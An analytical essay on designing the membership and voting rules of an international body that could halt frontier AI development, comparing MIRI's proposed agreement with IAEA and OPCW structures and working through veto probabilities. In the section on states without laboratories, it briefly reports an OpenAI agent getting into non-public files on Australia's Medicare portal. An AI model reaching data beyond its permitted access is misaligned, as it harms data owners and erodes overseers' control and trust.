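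Formal independence may not protect members from their own governments. Interpol's constitution requires members of its executive committee to represent the organisation, not their countries. In 2018 China detained Interpol's president, Meng Hongwei, on a trip home. Interpol announced his resignation, and a Chinese court later jailed him for bribery. Governments can also punish other countries' nationals, as the United States did in June 2025 when it imposed sanctions on four judges of the International Criminal Court. A treaty can give members legal immunity but can do little to protect their families.

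At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, delegates from 35 states sit on the board and make the political decisions. The director general and staff, who may not take instructions from any government, inspect sites and report to the board. A pause authority could similarly have independent members judge whether a system is dangerous and states decide whether to accept that judgement. How well this works depends mostly on what happens when the states disagree.

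### MIRI's agreement, article by article

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed two-level design for AI. All four lead authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The agreement would regulate training runs by the number of calculations they use, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the amount used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller runs would be allowed without it.

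These articles determine who has a say:

- Article III sets up an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, which acts only by consensus. The council appoints the Director-General of a technical body for four years, renewable once, and can recall them. Either state can veto any of the technical body's decisions. The council can invite other states to its debates and show them secret material, but they have no vote.
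- Article IV requires American and Chinese inspectors, both physically present at the site, to approve each monitored run in writing. The technical body can pause a run that shows worrying abilities or behaviour.
- Article VIII restricts certain research. Representatives of every signatory staff the division that keeps the list.
- Article XI makes the council the arbiter of disputes between signatories.
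- Article XIV requires the council's consensus for any fundamental amendment, and a review conference every three years.
- Article XV lets a state withdraw after 12 months' notice.

According to MIRI's *Summary*, the council will "initially and perhaps ultimately" consist of the two founders. Scher and colleagues expect that other states with leverage over AI may join. But Article IV specifies American and Chinese inspectors, so a third council member could not approve or refuse a training run unless the founders also amended that article.

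Consensus protects the Director-General from dismissal, because neither government could remove them alone. In 2002, the United States needed only to win a vote to remove the head of the chemical weapons agency. But under consensus, either government could keep the post vacant by refusing every candidate. The United States blocked appointments to the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in this way until, in December 2019, too few members remained to hear a case.

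### From fifteen seats to two

An earlier MIRI draft from 2025 looked much more like a UN agency. A conference of all the parties, with one vote each, would have set policy and the budget and elected ten members of a 15-seat council by region, for two-year terms. The other five seats would have gone to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. No state would have had a veto. A full council would have needed eight votes to order a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a site that another state suspects) and ten to appoint or recall the Director-General.

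The later agreement drops the elected seats and the conference's role as a governing body, and it replaces majority votes with consensus. The two founders also pay for the regular budget, which all parties would have shared under the earlier draft.

The reasons Scher and colleagues give for a small council probably explain the change. They argue that no agreement would work without both the United States and China, and that each further state whose consent is necessary would slow updates to the rules. They would leave other seats to negotiation, because powerful states will join only if joining serves their interests. This is realistic, since neither the United States nor China is likely to sign a treaty under which eight other governments could send inspectors into its largest data centres. They also compare the council to the IAEA's board, but the resemblance is slight, since that board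 has 35 member states and usually decides by simple majority.

### An American-led body

In May 2026 OpenAI suggested something between these two designs. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a US-led global body with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He named the IAEA as a model and proposed starting by linking CAISI, the US testing centre, with AI safety institutes in other countries.

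Lehane did not explain what "led" would mean for the seats. China might accept an American chair, but it would have little reason to join a body with a permanent American majority, because it would have to obey halts that it could never prevent.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes giving a network of national safety institutes the authority to pause development. The institutes already employ people who can test models, which would save years of recruitment. But the paper lists institutes in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, so China would have to be added. The institutes are also government bodies, and their delegates could hardly defy their own governments. In 2026, the White House removed the director of CAISI, the US institute, after four days.

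Nguyen and colleagues want allied governments and public-interest organisations to have seats on a US standards body. They expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry judge international standards. Sharing seats would make the body's certificates worth more in the markets where American companies sell their models. This would help a body whose approval companies want, but it would not bind China, which would be the main difficulty for a body that orders halts.

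The United States and China are far from any of these designs. China wants the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. It is also building a World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries, none of them Western, have agreed to establish, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI, Veja reports in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* (in Portuguese). The two countries have agreed to talk and to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks this may be close to the most that their relationship allows, according to VOA's *US,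 China plan AI incident channel*.

### How two agencies divide their seats

The IAEA's statute reserves seats on the agency's board for states with advanced nuclear technology. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, "including the production of source materials" such as uranium. If any of eight world regions has no state among the ten, the board also designates the most advanced state in that region. In practice, these designations fill 13 seats. The agency's general conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, under a formula that guarantees places to every region except North America.

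The chemical weapons agency, the OPCW, divides the seats on its council by region, then takes industry into account. Africa has nine seats, Asia nine, Eastern Europe five, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and Western Europe and other states, a group that includes the United States, ten. One more seat alternates between Asia and Latin America. Within these regional shares, 16 seats normally go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, judged by published data. Africa fills three of the 16, although its chemical industry is small by world standards.

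| Body | Seats | Seats by industry or power | Usual majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA board | 35 | 13, for advanced nuclear states | Simple majority of those voting |
| OPCW council | 41 | 16, for large chemical industries | Two thirds of all members (28 votes) |
| MIRI's earlier draft | 15 | 5, for permanent Security Council members | Simple majority |
| MIRI's agreement | 2 | 2, for the United States and China | Consensus |

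The IAEA's rule has let its board act against the wishes of some important states. In September 2005 the board found that Iran had broken its obligations, by 22 votes to one, with Russia and China among the 12 that abstained. A rule requiring every state's active consent would have prevented the finding.

States with large industries in the regulated field hold their seats more securely at the IAEA than at the OPCW. The IAEA designates the leading nuclear states for seats, whereas every member of the OPCW's council has to win election. In November 2023, Russia failed to win re-election to that council for the first time. If an AI body let the United States or China lose its seat in this way, that country might soon leave the body.

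### What would count as a large AI industry

States could measure the AI industry by computing power, by the number of frontier developers or by control of the chip supply, and each measure favours different countries.

Computing power is concentrated in the United States and China. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel put the American share of capacity in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%. If votes followed these shares, the United States alone could pass any measure that needed a simple or two-thirds majority. With an 80% threshold, it would also need the support of either China or countries holding at least half of the remaining capacity. Giving each leading state one seat would avoid this imbalance, but states would then have to agree on how to rank the countries that share the last 10%.

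The data would be hard to obtain because companies treat much of it as confidential. MIRI's agreement would require each state to register, within 120 days, every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, and that register could supply the figures. But an American company's data centre in the Gulf would count for the host state if the register assigned clusters by location, and for the United States if it assigned them by ownership. Basing seats on capacity would also reward governments for building more of it, even though the body may need to slow development down.

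Counting developers would again favour the United States and China, and perhaps bring in France, the home of Mistral. Companies can move, merge or split, so this measure would be easy to manipulate. States could also disagree about where to count companies such as Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner.

Some countries with few frontier AI developers are essential to the supply of AI chips. MIRI points out that the American company Nvidia designs most AI chips and Taiwan's TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. South Korean firms make much of the specialised memory. A state that can cut off one of these steps can help enforce a halt almost anywhere, so it has a strong claim to a seat. The IAEA similarly takes uranium production into account when it allocates seats.

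Taiwan has the strongest such claim but is the least likely to get a seat, because China would not accept it as a member state. It has no seat at the IAEA either, but it allows the agency's inspections through an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest the same solution for AI. Taiwan would then have to obey rules on its most valuable industry without a vote on them, and rely on the United States to represent it.

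A body could combine these measures by giving one seat each to the two states with the most computing power, and two or three seats to states that control an essential step in the chip supply. Together, these members would control most of what a halt physically requires. But none of the measures gives a seat to a country merely because AI might harm it.

### What a veto does to a halt

When every state on a council must agree, agreement becomes much less likely as the number of states grows. If each state consents independently with probability 0.8, the chance that all *n* consent is 0.8ⁿ. The table applies this formula first to a rule that requires every state's consent to a halt, then to one that keeps work stopped until every state agrees to resume it.

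| States with a veto | Halt goes ahead | Work stays stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 36% |
| 5 | 33% | 67% |
| 15 | 3.5% | 96.5% |

A majority rule avoids most of this loss. Fifteen such states would reach a simple majority for a halt 99.6% of the time and a two-thirds majority 94% of the time. The figures change if states follow their allies. If the fifteen formed three blocs whose members always voted together, all fifteen would consent 51% of the time, as if there were only three states.

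The assumption that states are equally willing to approve a halt is more misleading. A halt order will usually apply to a developer in one of the council's own states. Suppose a two-state council needs both members' consent. If the developer's state consents 30% of the time and the other state 80%, 24% of proposed halts go ahead (0.3 × 0.8). *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) makes the same point about nuclear treaties, under which states with a Security Council veto can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions.

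The veto has the opposite effect where stopping is the default. If each of two states would wrongly allow a dangerous project to resume 20% of the time, and either can refuse, the project restarts only 4% of the time. But the veto also keeps some safe work stopped. If each state would allow a safe project 80% of the time, the project fails to get both approvals 36% of the time.

MIRI's agreement mostly uses the veto in this protective way, so that a training run doesn't go ahead if the parties fail to agree. Runs above the upper limit are illegal unless the technical body exempts them, and either founder can veto an exemption. Smaller monitored runs can't begin until both countries' inspectors approve. A state that discovers an illegal run must halt it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval, which is also subject to a veto.

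The protection is weaker once a run has begun. The technical body decides whether to pause a run partway through, so as Article III stands, the host country could veto the pause. In an emergency, the Director-General can tighten the training limits at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments accept it. The council must also approve challenge inspections by consensus, which apparently lets either founder block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting the United States and China use their own intelligence services to verify each other's compliance, but other states would have no such means.

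The OPCW and the WTO have rules that could close these gaps. When a state asks the OPCW for a challenge inspection, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Neither the state that asked nor the state under suspicion may vote. By 2025 no state had requested such an inspection, so the rule was untested in practice. At the WTO, a panel's ruling on a trade dispute takes effect unless all members agree to reject it or one of the parties appeals. A pause authority could likewise let its independent members order a halt that stands unless every state on the council votes to cancel it. In the example with an unwilling host, both states would want to cancel only 14% of the time (0.7 × 0.2), so 86% of halts would stand instead of 24%.

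The default can even be built into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes AI chips that enforce an agreed set of rules and accept changes only with signatures from certain key states or a large majority. If the rules expired without a new agreement, the chips could fall back on stricter ones. A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes a possible advantage in letting any signing state hold up the whole industry, since the risks are global. It also discusses requiring approval from only a set number of the states. If any four of five could approve a change, the chance of approval in the example would rise from 33% to 74%. But according to the paper, major states would probably reject any arrangement that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely, and a state that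 makes its own chips could gradually leave by producing ordinary ones.

A ban that stands by default also reduces the damage if states fail to agree on members. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning large training runs first and leaving the creation of an enforcement agency to later talks, but sets no rule for the agency's membership. The ban could end once the agency had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. If the talks about seats failed, the ban would remain, but no international body would enforce it.

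### Secret evidence, visas and spies

Members of an international body may not be allowed to see the system they are judging. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that a US order aimed only at foreign nationals led Anthropic to take two models offline for everyone in June 2026, because the company could not check users' nationality. A similar order could stop a French or Chinese member from examining a model just before a vote on it. The treaty would have to exempt members and inspectors from such national rules.

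States have shared secret evidence to win votes they badly wanted. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general showed the agency's 35-state board American satellite photographs of a North Korean nuclear site in a closed session. The photographs helped persuade the board to demand a special inspection, though North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Photographs are easier to share than test results that show how a model breaks into computer systems, because those results could help a rival build the same capability. MIRI's agreement would let staff read training code and data at the facility, with a log of what they read, but would forbid inspectors to take data away. A delegation will be harder to convince if it has to depend on a summary from its rival's staff.

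Travel restrictions could keep suitable members from attending meetings. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets. Since 2020, the United States has refused visas to some Chinese researchers with links to military programmes. In 2014 it also refused a visa to Iran's chosen ambassador to the UN, even though it had promised to admit delegates when it became the UN's host.

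A headquarters in a third country would help, but inspectors would still have to reach the data centres. MIRI's agreement requires these to be within about 12 hours of an international airport, but inspectors would also need visas. The chemical weapons treaty requires states to issue inspectors multiple-entry visas in advance, valid for at least two years. An AI treaty could require the same visas for members and their alternates. China would still have to let its own experts leave, and might send officials it trusts in place of its best scientists.

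States could spy on the body or use it to spy on one another. Nguyen and colleagues expect any body with early access to every frontier model to become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets, and a seat would give a foreign intelligence service a legitimate way in. Governments have misused inspections before. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Many of those inspectors were on loan from governments. Later that year the Security Council replaced the inspection body with one that employed its staff directly.

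Direct employment makes divided loyalty less likely but doesn't rule it out. A pause authority could also limit what each person sees, letting a member read the evidence about one model without getting a copy of the model itself. Dropping national intelligence altogether would be a mistake. According to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, the IAEA discovered secret nuclear work in Iraq and Iran partly with the help of intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

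### States that bear the risk without a laboratory

Australia has no frontier developer, but in 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal. A government review found that the agent had reached no sensitive personal data. If only the United States and China sat on the council, Australia could complain about such an incident but could not vote to halt the system responsible.

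Other countries in this position are asking for a say. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a few companies, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged governments to agree within a year on a common framework for managing AI's risks, with credible independent oversight. Participants also asked for shared regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power.

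The second request shows that countries without laboratories would not necessarily vote for more halts. The UN collected over 1,500 submissions before its AI dialogue in July. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank building countries' own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A government that hopes to get cheap medical AI from a halted model may want the halt lifted quickly, and another might trade its vote for chips.

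MIRI's proposed agreement would give countries without a council seat a reason to join, but little power. They would keep access to supervised AI chips, which non-members would lose, and would pay nothing towards the regular budget. They could request challenge inspections and send staff, but could not vote on the result.

### Starting with few members or with many

The case for starting with the United States and China is that a halt in both countries would cover about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Two governments can also meet within hours, and they can keep a secret more easily than forty can. A body that waits for a broad treaty may be set up too late.

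The two founders could still agree to take a risk that falls on everyone. A veto protects against one reckless government, but not if both want to restart because each fears losing time or their companies are pressing them. Other states might then ignore the rules and build their own systems. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without worldwide enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every state in the coalition, even though only two would govern it.

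A body with many member states would make it harder to dismiss a halt as a deal between two superpowers. It would also bring in the states that make chips, host data centres or could shelter a developer that moves abroad. The chemical weapons treaty, for example, has 193 parties, so a company could move to very few countries to avoid its rules.

But a council with broad membership may fail to attract the states it most needs. The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel, which has no power over anyone, so it is unlikely to let a council of 15 or 41 states halt its leading companies. It might join only a council in which it can't be outvoted.

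The two founders, the United States and China, could keep their vetoes and share the body with three members elected by the other parties. Halted work would resume only if both founders and at least one elected member agreed. If each state independently approves safe work 80% of the time, such work would resume in 63.5% of cases, compared with 64% if only the founders voted. If each wrongly approves dangerous work 20% of the time, it would resume in 2% of cases instead of 4%. The elected members would matter most when both founders wanted to restart, because a refusal by all three would keep the work stopped. To prevent the founders from trading access to chips for the one vote they need, the treaty could fix each state's access in advance, regardless of how it votes.
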